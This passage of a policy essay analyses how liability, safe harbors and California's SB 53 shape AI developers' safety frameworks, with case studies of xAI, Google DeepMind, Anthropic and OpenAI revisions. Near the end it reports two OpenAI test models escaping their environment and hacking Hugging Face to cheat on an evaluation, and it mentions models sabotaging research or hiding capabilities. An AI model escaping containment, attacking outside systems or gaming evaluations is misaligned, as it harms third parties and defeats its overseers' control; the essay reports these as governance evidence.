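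A safe harbor based on a developer's own framework keeps the low minimum but removes the liability that made a low minimum reasonable. Shavell noted that, as a general legal principle, a company that met regulatory requirements could still be sued, and he took this as a sign that the law roughly matched the theory.

Uncertainty is a better argument for some kind of safe harbor. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) studies companies that don't know how much care a court will require. A company that is only slightly unsure tends to be too careful, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of being found negligent. A company that is very unsure tends to take too little care, because even a lot of extra spending might not satisfy the court. The paper's example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology.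 Frontier AI seems like a good example today, so developers may well be right that unclear liability gives them poor guidance.

But Kolstad and colleagues propose a known minimum standard with negligence liability still in force above it. The minimum should normally be lower than the ideal level of care, since the two incentives add together, and a minimum would make matters worse if companies were already too careful. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also finds that combining the two may be best when compensation is only partial, as it must be for people who die. These papers support telling developers what the law expects. They give little support to granting immunity for meeting a low minimum, and a developer that could write the minimum itself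 wouldn't even need the state to clarify anything.

### Reputation and customers

Developers have reasons to be careful that don't depend on courts. Customers may prefer a company with a strict framework, and researchers may prefer to work there. If these preferences are worth $30 million times s to the developer, the developer facing 40% of the harm chooses s = 0.35 instead of 0.2, and the developer with immunity for following its own framework chooses s = 0.15 instead of 0.05.

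Reputation thus triples the strictness of the immune developer's framework, but the safe harbor still cuts strictness by more than half. The immune developer would choose a strictness of 0.5 only if the reputational gain were $100 million times s, which equals the entire harm that precaution prevents.

It is hard to know how large this gain is. The UK Government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* concludes that reputation encourages companies to join a voluntary scheme only if the people who matter to them know about the scheme and think well of it. A business choosing an AI supplier might notice a missing framework, but would need some expertise to notice that its tests were too easy.

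Customers can also pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms that adapt and deploy it. The supplier faces no liability and no direct damage to its reputation, but it still invests in safety because the firms want to avoid accidents and will pay for extra safety training. An extension in which the supplier is liable gives similar results. So immunity need not reduce precaution to the legal minimum when customers bear the losses from accidents. This result is less reassuring for catastrophes, which would mostly hurt people who aren't customers. In the earlier power station example, the customer would have paid for protection mainly against its own losses, not the electricity company's.

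### Promising less than the company does

So far the developer has followed its framework exactly, but actual precautions vary. Testers fall ill, managers shorten reviews before a launch, and contractors forget to log results. Suppose the developer's level of precaution is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and each breach of the framework costs it $50 million in penalties, legal fees and lost business.

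If the developer writes 0.5 in its framework, it has about a 50% chance of falling short and an expected cost of $25 million. Writing 0.4 reduces the chance to about 16% and the expected cost to about $8 million. Writing 0.3 reduces them to about 2% and a little over $1 million. The developer saves nearly $24 million on average by promising 0.3 instead of 0.5, without changing anything it does.

A developer might still write a stricter framework to impress its customers. If the reputational gain of $30 million times s depends on the published text, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces that gain by $6 million. The developer saves much more than that on breaches, and its best promise is about 0.3.

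Car manufacturers faced a similar problem under the Clean Air Act. To sell a vehicle, a manufacturer had to submit specifications that might affect emissions and get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency. As Braithwaite recounts, Chrysler paid civil penalties for departing from some of its specifications. It argued that its vehicles had stayed within the federal emission limits, but an appeals court upheld the penalties. The ruling kept the certificates meaningful, but it also gave manufacturers a reason to submit looser specifications in the next application, as far as the agency would allow.

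A weak framework is not good evidence of weak precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers' frameworks, cautions that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes.

This should be more reassuring in California than it would have been in Illinois. SB 53 leaves negligence claims in place, so a developer that lowers its promises to avoid fines still has a financial reason to take more precautions than it promises. Under SB 3444, only reputation, customers and the consciences of its staff would have kept its actual precautions at 0.5.

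A small fine by itself may lead developers to write frameworks that overpromise instead of cautious ones. If a breach cost this developer only $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, and the $30 million reputational gain still depended on the text, it would do better to promise more than it does in practice. Raising the promise by 0.1 would earn $3 million, while even a certain fine would cost $1 million. SB 53's rules against misleading statements make overpromising riskier, and a developer caught breaking its word would probably lose some of the reputation it had gained, so the real cost of a breach should be well above $1 million.

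### Deciding not to find out

Penalties can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyzes laws that require companies to write their own plans for reducing risks, and considers what happens if the government enforces only the plans companies choose to write.

In their example, a company has a 10% chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million. Studying its operations is worth up to $100,000, so the company does the study if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to make that change at a cost of $2 million, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000. The company then doesn't do the study, so the public loses even the improvement that the company would have made voluntarily.

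An AI developer could reason similarly about a test that might reveal a new danger. If its framework requires expensive safeguards whenever a test gives a bad result, the developer has less reason to run tests that the framework doesn't require. A duty to test would help, but only if somebody could tell a serious test from a superficial one.

### Vague promises

A developer's expected penalty depends on the chance that it breaks a promise, the chance that someone can prove it, and the size of the penalty. The developer can therefore reduce its expected penalty without promising less by making its promises hard to check.

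The developer whose practice averages 0.5 could write a framework that promises ten days of testing and other precise steps that amount to 0.5. If the attorney general could prove 90% of shortfalls, the expected cost of breaches would be $22.5 million. If the framework promised "extensive testing" instead, and the attorney general could prove only 10% of shortfalls, the expected cost would be $2.5 million. Lowering the promise to a precise 0.4 would leave it at about $7 million. In this example, the developer does better with the vague promise, and it keeps its reputation for strictness if readers don't notice the difference.

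Coglianese and Lazer found the same difficulty in the criteria that regulators write for companies' plans. When a rule calls for an "appropriate" procedure, neither the company nor the inspector may know what that means, and a sympathetic inspector can interpret it in the company's favor. Very specific criteria are easier to enforce but take away the flexibility that companies were meant to gain by planning for themselves.

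Vagueness also carries some risk for the developer. After a disaster, a judge may decide that a promise of "extensive testing" required far more testing than the developer did. Given what Kolstad and colleagues found about uncertainty, a cautious company might prefer a precise promise that is easy to keep. Either a vague promise or an easy one would protect the public less than a precise and demanding one.

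### Rules that companies write and regulators approve

Companies should sometimes write their own rules. Braithwaite proposed in 1982 that governments require each company to do so, and that an agency approve the rules or send them back if they were too lenient. The public could comment on drafts, and the state could punish violations. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1995) develop this into a broader theory of what they call enforced self-regulation, in which a company proposes its own standards to avoid harsher and less tailored ones imposed by the state.

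Requiring an agency's approval would change the result of the example considerably. If the agency rejected any framework below 0.4, a developer seeking immunity would write 0.4 and spend $16 million on precautions. The total cost to society would be $76 million, almost as low as with the ideal outside standard. The damage in the original case comes much more from letting the developer decide that 0.05 is enough than from letting it write the framework.

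The theory also gives a company a reason to propose a serious standard only if the company believes the agency will otherwise impose one it likes less. Under SB 3444, a developer that wrote no protocol would have faced only ordinary liability, not a stricter state standard.

Braithwaite anticipated that companies would write rules to get around the spirit of the law, and admitted there was "no satisfactory answer" to this objection. Company lawyers would study the draft more closely than any official, and officials would miss some loopholes. Braithwaite still suspected that simple rules written for one company would be no easier to evade than complicated rules written for everyone, but thought only evidence could settle the question. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes Ayres and Braithwaite for taking too little account of how interest groups influence regulators. That influence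 would make approval less valuable than the arithmetic suggests.

Coglianese and Lazer think company-written plans make most sense when companies differ greatly or their technology changes quickly, and when regulators have trouble measuring the results. Frontier AI fits this quite well. But they warn that if regulators can't evaluate the planning, companies will probably produce plans that minimize their own costs. The 0.05 framework is an example of such a plan. The conditions that make self-written rules attractive for AI also make it hard for an agency to reject bad ones.

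### Which assumptions matter

The exact figures depend on the formulas, but the direction of the result depends on only a few assumptions. Stricter precautions cost the developer more, liability gives it some reason to take them, the safe harbor gives the same protection to every framework that meets the minimum, and the developer gains nothing else from strictness. Under these assumptions, the developer will write the minimum framework.

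Real protection might be less complete. If following its framework only halved the developer's expected liability, to 20% of the harm, the developer would choose 0.1, half the original 0.2. SB 3444's exception for recklessness could also have raised the real minimum for a company that knew of a grave danger.

The developer also has to understand its own risks. If it believes expected harm is half its true size, partial liability leads it to choose 0.1. It would then expect to pay only $19 million without a safe harbor, so it would turn down an outside standard of 0.5 that costs $25 million. Voluntary safe harbors are therefore least likely to attract the developers that most underestimate the danger. Shavell finds that when companies lack information the regulator has, compulsory regulation becomes more valuable the more they underestimate the risk. Legislators could not rely on this finding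 for AI if, as seems likely, developers usually know more than regulators.

The most questionable assumption is that money spent on meeting an outside standard buys as much safety as money spent on precautions the developer chooses. A standard could require tests that no longer detect anything important. If the developer spent $25 million to meet an outdated standard that prevented only $25 million of expected harm, instead of $50 million, the cost to society would be $100 million, compared with $95.25 million under the developer's own weak framework. To improve on liability alone, the outside standard would have to prevent at least $41 million of expected harm for the same spending, or 82% of what well-chosen precautions could have prevented.

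## Vague wording, revisions and separate documents for regulators

A developer can reduce its exposure to penalties without breaking its framework. It can word its promises so loosely that nobody can prove it broke them, or revise a promise before it becomes burdensome to keep. It can also put its most demanding promises in a voluntary policy and give regulators a different document. AI companies did all of these things in 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence that they did them because of the law.

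### How much the frameworks promise

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from SaferAI, an organization that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider".

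Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, since the researchers compared a young industry with industries that have had decades to learn. The composite's 51% is more informative, because every commitment in it already appeared in some developer's framework. The gap between the composite and the median developer was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. Developers could have borrowed well-known practices such as internal audits and dedicated risk officers from banking, but most didn't promise them. In risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, even the composite scored only 28%, so developers may not yet know what to promise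 in that area.

Many of the lost points came from wording that leaves the decision to the company. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk were "material and unjustifiable". xAI would judge whether a risk fit that description, and could still choose not to act if it did. Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels", but neither company defined its phrase. Most developers described dangerous capabilities in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. None gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards).

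Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a dangerous model might not reach it if a rival had already released a similar one. Such a framework can loosen without being revised, and the developer never has to explain the change.

An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had broken any of these promises, which is why the model developer in the previous section did better by promising "extensive testing" than by promising ten days of testing. But vague wording can also have honest causes. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial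 to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company in this position could write a precise threshold, but it might measure the wrong thing.

### Precise thresholds and the models they cover

A precise threshold makes a possible breach easier to notice. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It describes a rule xAI published in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding.

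Outsiders could spot this conflict within days because xAI had given a number. They couldn't have done so if xAI had promised to release only "acceptably honest" models. Even with the number, xAI could still argue about which models the rule covered.

Google had a similar dispute in February 2026. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation.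 Gallagher infers, perhaps wrongly, that Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. If so, users had a new frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of the old one.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, explains that OpenAI did this as a precaution. The company wasn't sure the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests.

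OpenAI had set out in a table what follows from a High rating. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the column of safeguards includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. In a neighboring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model's ability to get past technical controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

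The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had recently realized the framework's wording "is ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

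OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. On OpenAI's reading, the need for safeguards depended on this ability, but the company acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for it. It also describes its after-the-fact monitoring of the model's internal use as inadequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

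The critics' reading seems more natural, though the text gives OpenAI some support. A separate table of less developed risks calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy also has High capabilities in any area, which suggests that the company had linked autonomy with High capabilities. But if that general rule already covered cybersecurity, the specific line about large-scale internal deployment would add very little. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

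The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan did not report a fine or a ruling, and neither did Gallagher, whose article appeared at least six weeks after the release. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a company releases a model.

OpenAI wrote the disputed table in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, so it is unlikely to have chosen the wording to escape that law. The ambiguity still let OpenAI choose between two readings after it knew which one its model satisfied, and describe the less demanding one as a clarification. The episode may also have taught other companies' lawyers that specific wording is risky, since one specific line in a table of safeguards was enough to produce a public accusation of lawbreaking, and a vaguer line would probably have caused OpenAI no trouble.

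### Weaker revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost points as a result. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to letting outside testers try to break its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might show qualified testers unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies became a statement that it "may" do so. xAI also removed capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them.

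Losing the thresholds may matter less than it seems, because Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders. But the timing is awkward for xAI, which removed them when one of its models had already passed them and they would have begun to constrain it.

Google DeepMind made smaller changes of a similar kind between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 included a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 compares progress with unspecified "historical rates" instead. Google DeepMind had said that it would update its safety arguments through further testing, but now said that it might do so if it considered this necessary. It replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision letting it consider competitors' risks when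 deciding whether to release a model.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They caution that the companies may have been correcting poorly calibrated promises, but without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat. SB 53's requirement to justify material changes should help a little.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was more mixed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. But the company stopped tracking persuasion as a category of danger, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The same critic was happy overall to see an update and noted that the company was not strictly required to make one. OpenAI also dropped a promise, made in its 2023 trial framework, to maintain a team effort to find new kinds of risk.

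### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic made the most widely discussed revision on February 24, 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

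Anthropic now separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it will maintain its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. It has moved a higher standard of security, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, to the recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and has promised a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

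The old promise was weaker than many people thought. GovAI points to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to relax its initially strong safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new version, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons, and none was a fear of legal penalties. A developer that paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The thresholds were hard to measure, governments had been slow to act, and some of the higher security standards might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic also said it could have solved its problem by defining the higher safeguards in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this option because doing so "would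 undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. A safe harbor based on a developer's own framework would reward developers for choosing that option.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a passage quoted by Gallagher that the old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. The company in Coglianese and Lazer's example has much the same incentive when it avoids studies that might reveal costly problems, but its costs come from a regulator, while the pressure on Anthropic came from a policy it could change whenever it liked.

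Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They argued that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it thought would do more harm than good. It could keep the promise and rely on the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

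This is a good argument against treating every weaker framework as a loss of safety. If Anthropic would never have paused, the old text gave the public a false impression, and the new text corrects it. But a promise can change what a company does. Williams and Freund accept that the pause commitment made a dangerous release more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that dropping it makes such a release more likely. They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have added with little sacrifice, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Competition doesn't explain very well why a company would avoid such commitments.

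### OpenAI rewrites its framework

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its Astra model. Eleven days later, it said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's promise to halt work on Critical models was still in force. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller work continued. Whether this counts as halting "further development" depends on how much work that phrase covers, and on whether a model reaches a threshold when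 its developer can't rule out that it has.

This rewrite is hard to classify as stronger or weaker. OpenAI had to specify safeguards that the old text did not, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on better monitoring and containment throughout training. The company said these measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But specifying the safeguards also ends the duty to halt, and the old framework contains no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether the new safeguards are demanding or merely convenient.

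### Two documents for two audiences

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It said this would be its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California can therefore fine Anthropic for violating the compliance framework, but generally not for violating the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The compliance document covers some risks that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy omits, including cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. But it seems weaker on what the company must do about a dangerous model. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues had both documents and chose to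 score the voluntary policy, then at version 2.2, because they considered it more comprehensive.

When SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, which was separate from its legal framework. Anthropic had welcomed the law partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition grew. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, though it did so openly and at length. Keeping the documents separate probably made little difference here. Even if the voluntary policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could have dropped the commitment and published its reasons within 30 days, which is roughly what it did. A separate document protects a company more if it breaks a commitment without first withdrawing it.

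OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026, with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the European Code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy. The table compares the two documents on several points, using the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's own policy) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal document) |
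|---|---|---|
| A model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many critical systems by itself | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Large-scale internal use of a model at the next level down in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment, though OpenAI disputes when they apply | No specific safeguards; covers internal models "in some cases" |
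| Type of safeguards | Lists kinds of safeguards for each threshold, with examples | "Appropriate" measures for the model and its use |
| Smallest disaster it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage |
| Main areas of risk | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |

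OpenAI's legal document is broader than its own policy, mainly because the laws required the company to address much smaller disasters, as well as risks such as manipulation that it had stopped tracking. However, OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and hasn't set real thresholds for it.

The older document, the Preparedness Framework, is stricter about what OpenAI must do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI copied the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold into the legal document almost word for word, but left out the instruction to halt development. When OpenAI reported in August that Astra might have reached that threshold, continuing to develop the model could have violated the Preparedness Framework, but probably not the legal document, as long as OpenAI judged the risk acceptable.

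SB 53's rule against misleading statements also applies to the voluntary policies, so OpenAI would take a legal risk by publishing a commitment there that it did not intend to keep. The legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and a prosecutor might argue that this makes those details part of the legal framework. The legal document is only a summary for European purposes, so OpenAI may have promised European regulators more than the public can see.

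There are good reasons to keep two documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for things like existential threats, while SB 53's definition starts at 50 deaths, and a single text covering both could be confusing. Separation may also protect the voluntary policies. If Anthropic and OpenAI could be fined over any sentence in them, their lawyers would probably want fewer ambitious sentences, and researchers would lose a useful account of what the companies consider good practice.

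But a legal document can be more precise than OpenAI's, at least about timing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that must comply with SB 53 and the European Code. It commits a developer to quick evaluations during development each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and again after each later stage of training. In its legal document, OpenAI says it may conduct such evaluations "from time to time" at "appropriate trigger points". METR, however, faces no fines if a developer misses one of the template's deadlines, and it doesn't claim that following the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

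### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The Next Web reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

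On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development. The company had not supported the bill before Governor Newsom signed it. The legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether legislators could act on the request.

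This looks odd for a company that had just published a permissive legal framework. One explanation is that OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI, while the statute also binds its competitors. A company may want everyone to take an expensive precaution that it would refuse to take alone. Anthropic explained its own revision with the same reasoning.

OpenAI's request also has less flattering explanations. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the new costs could become a "moat" against smaller developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. The request was also fairly narrow. OpenAI defined the incidents as conduct that could bypass another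 organization's security and compromise its confidential information, which fits the Hugging Face case closely but leaves out many other accidents.

Whatever the motives behind it, the request is evidence that developers don't always prefer the weakest rules. It fits better with developers preferring weak commitments when only they are bound, and stronger ones when everybody is.

### Did the law make the frameworks weaker?

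Most of the weak wording predates SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the May version of Anthropic's, and xAI made its revisions between February and August. The law's penalties can't have directly caused that wording, but companies knew during 2025 that such laws were likely, and their lawyers may have prepared for them.

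Competition explains much of the rest. A developer under pressure to protect its returns would want looser promises even if no state could fine it. In July 2024, more than a year before SB 53, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher cites their prediction when discussing Anthropic's revision.

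If competition is the main reason developers weaken their promises, they should weaken burdensome ones in all their documents, including voluntary policies. If the main reason is fear of penalties, they should weaken promises that a regulator could check, mostly in documents it can enforce. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment fits the first pattern. OpenAI's legal document fits the second, since OpenAI kept the thresholds in both texts but left the firmest consequence out of the enforceable one. That difference is the best evidence so far that legal exposure affects what developers write, but it is only one comparison, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for keeping the legal document short.

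A better test would score successive versions of each developer's framework on the same criteria. The twelve versions that METR listed in December 2025 would make a good baseline, and SaferAI has already scored most or all of them. Researchers could score the versions from 2026 and 2027, treating legal and voluntary documents separately. They would also need to compare these developers with ones that SB 53 doesn't cover because they earn too little or train smaller models. If covered developers' promises became vaguer while the others' stayed the same, the law would be a more likely cause. The developers in the two groups would still differ in size and in how dangerous their models were, so researchers would have to look at which promises changed as well as how many.

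Scores alone couldn't show whether anyone was less safe. Researchers would also need records of what developers did, such as how long they tested each model, how often they delayed a release, and which safeguards they used.

Even a careful study of SB 53 would give only indirect evidence about safe harbors, because California fines developers without shielding them from lawsuits. A direct test would compare the frameworks developers wrote before and after a state let them claim immunity of the kind in SB 3444.

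## How much liability remains after the protection applies

SB 3444 would have given developers nearly complete immunity for the largest disasters, but a legislature can also attach much weaker protection to a developer's own framework. A weak framework does less harm when the protection is weaker, because victims can still ask a court to decide whether the developer was careful enough.

### What courts ask without a safe harbor

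In a negligence suit, the court asks what a reasonable company would have done in the circumstances. Common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question. The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 shipping case. In Whitney's abridgment, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Other crews had received a weather report and taken shelter, but the radios on these two tugs didn't work. The radios belonged to the crews, and only one company on the coast supplied radios to its tugs, but the court still held the tugs liable. It wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide which precautions are necessary.

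The electricity company in the earlier example could therefore argue that the developer was careless to test its model only on tasks lasting up to an hour, since most other developers had moved to tasks lasting several days. Even if every developer still used one-hour tasks, the company could argue that the whole industry was careless. The company would have a harder case to make than the coal owners did, because a tugboat radio was cheap and fairly reliable. It would also have to prove that longer tests would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the results.

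*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force because a court could consider them when deciding what is reasonable. For example, it could look at the risk management guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, even though no law requires developers to follow it. It could presumably look at other developers' safety frameworks too, so one company's strict framework might help the victims of a less careful company. That evidence would become less useful if a safe harbor led most developers to weaken their frameworks.

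### Why a company's own rules do not set the standard

Courts treat a company's internal rules much as they treat industry custom. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (Boehm, 2002), Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of an Indiana Wal-Mart. Under the store's manual, employees were never to leave a spill unattended, though witnesses disagreed about whether it applied outdoors. The trial judge told the jury that breaches of the manual tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary. The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000 and reduced them to $420,000 because she was partly at fault.

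The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Wal-Mart might have set rules stricter than ordinary care for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping the store attractive or protecting its merchandise. Even if the manual reflected Wal-Mart's view of ordinary care, that view was irrelevant because the law applies an objective standard. A company's belief that it is acting reasonably is no defense if its conduct falls short, and a company that aims higher than the law requires isn't negligent merely because it misses its own target. Justice Boehm wrote that the rule encourages companies to follow best practices without making them legal duties. If juries could treat every broken rule as negligence, the safest course for a company would be to write fewer rules.

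Other courts have reached similar conclusions. In a case about a medical emergency at an elementary school, an appeals court criticized an instruction that let the jury find the school negligent simply because, for instance, it had not put together a first aid team (Indiana Courts, 2010). In a Florida case, a customer who fell from a supermarket scale wanted to use the store's procedures manual to show where the scale should have been. According to a guide for defense lawyers from USLAW, the court held that the jury could see a relevant manual, but that the store was entitled to an instruction that its rules did not set the legal standard. New York's highest court went further and held, in Boehm's summary, that breaking a rule that demands more than reasonable care is not even evidence of negligence.

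Under the Indiana rule, the developer that promised ten days of tests and stopped after nine could argue that reasonable care required fewer than ten days. The developer that promised to test with one-hour tasks and did so would gain nothing by proving it had kept its promise. SB 3444 would have reversed both results.

Negligence law still gives companies some reason to write modest rules. Jurors who hear that a company broke its own safety policy may hold that against the company, whatever the judge tells them. Wright's lawyer prepared for this during jury selection by asking a potential juror how she would feel if she hadn't followed the procedures in her own employer's handbook. The USLAW guide warns that plaintiffs' lawyers often use expert witnesses to present an internal policy as the standard of care. A legislature that wanted to protect ambitious frameworks could pass a statute applying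 New York's rule to AI developers. Developers could then promise more than the law requires without giving plaintiffs something to use against them, and victims could still sue developers that took too little care.

### From immunity to a bar on punitive damages

Full immunity is the strongest protection. Under SB 3444, the electricity company could not have won by proving that the developer was careless to choose one-hour tasks. It would have needed to show that the developer was reckless, departed from its protocol before release, or failed to meet the bill's publication requirements. It could also have argued that the accident fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm, perhaps because a person had directed the attack.

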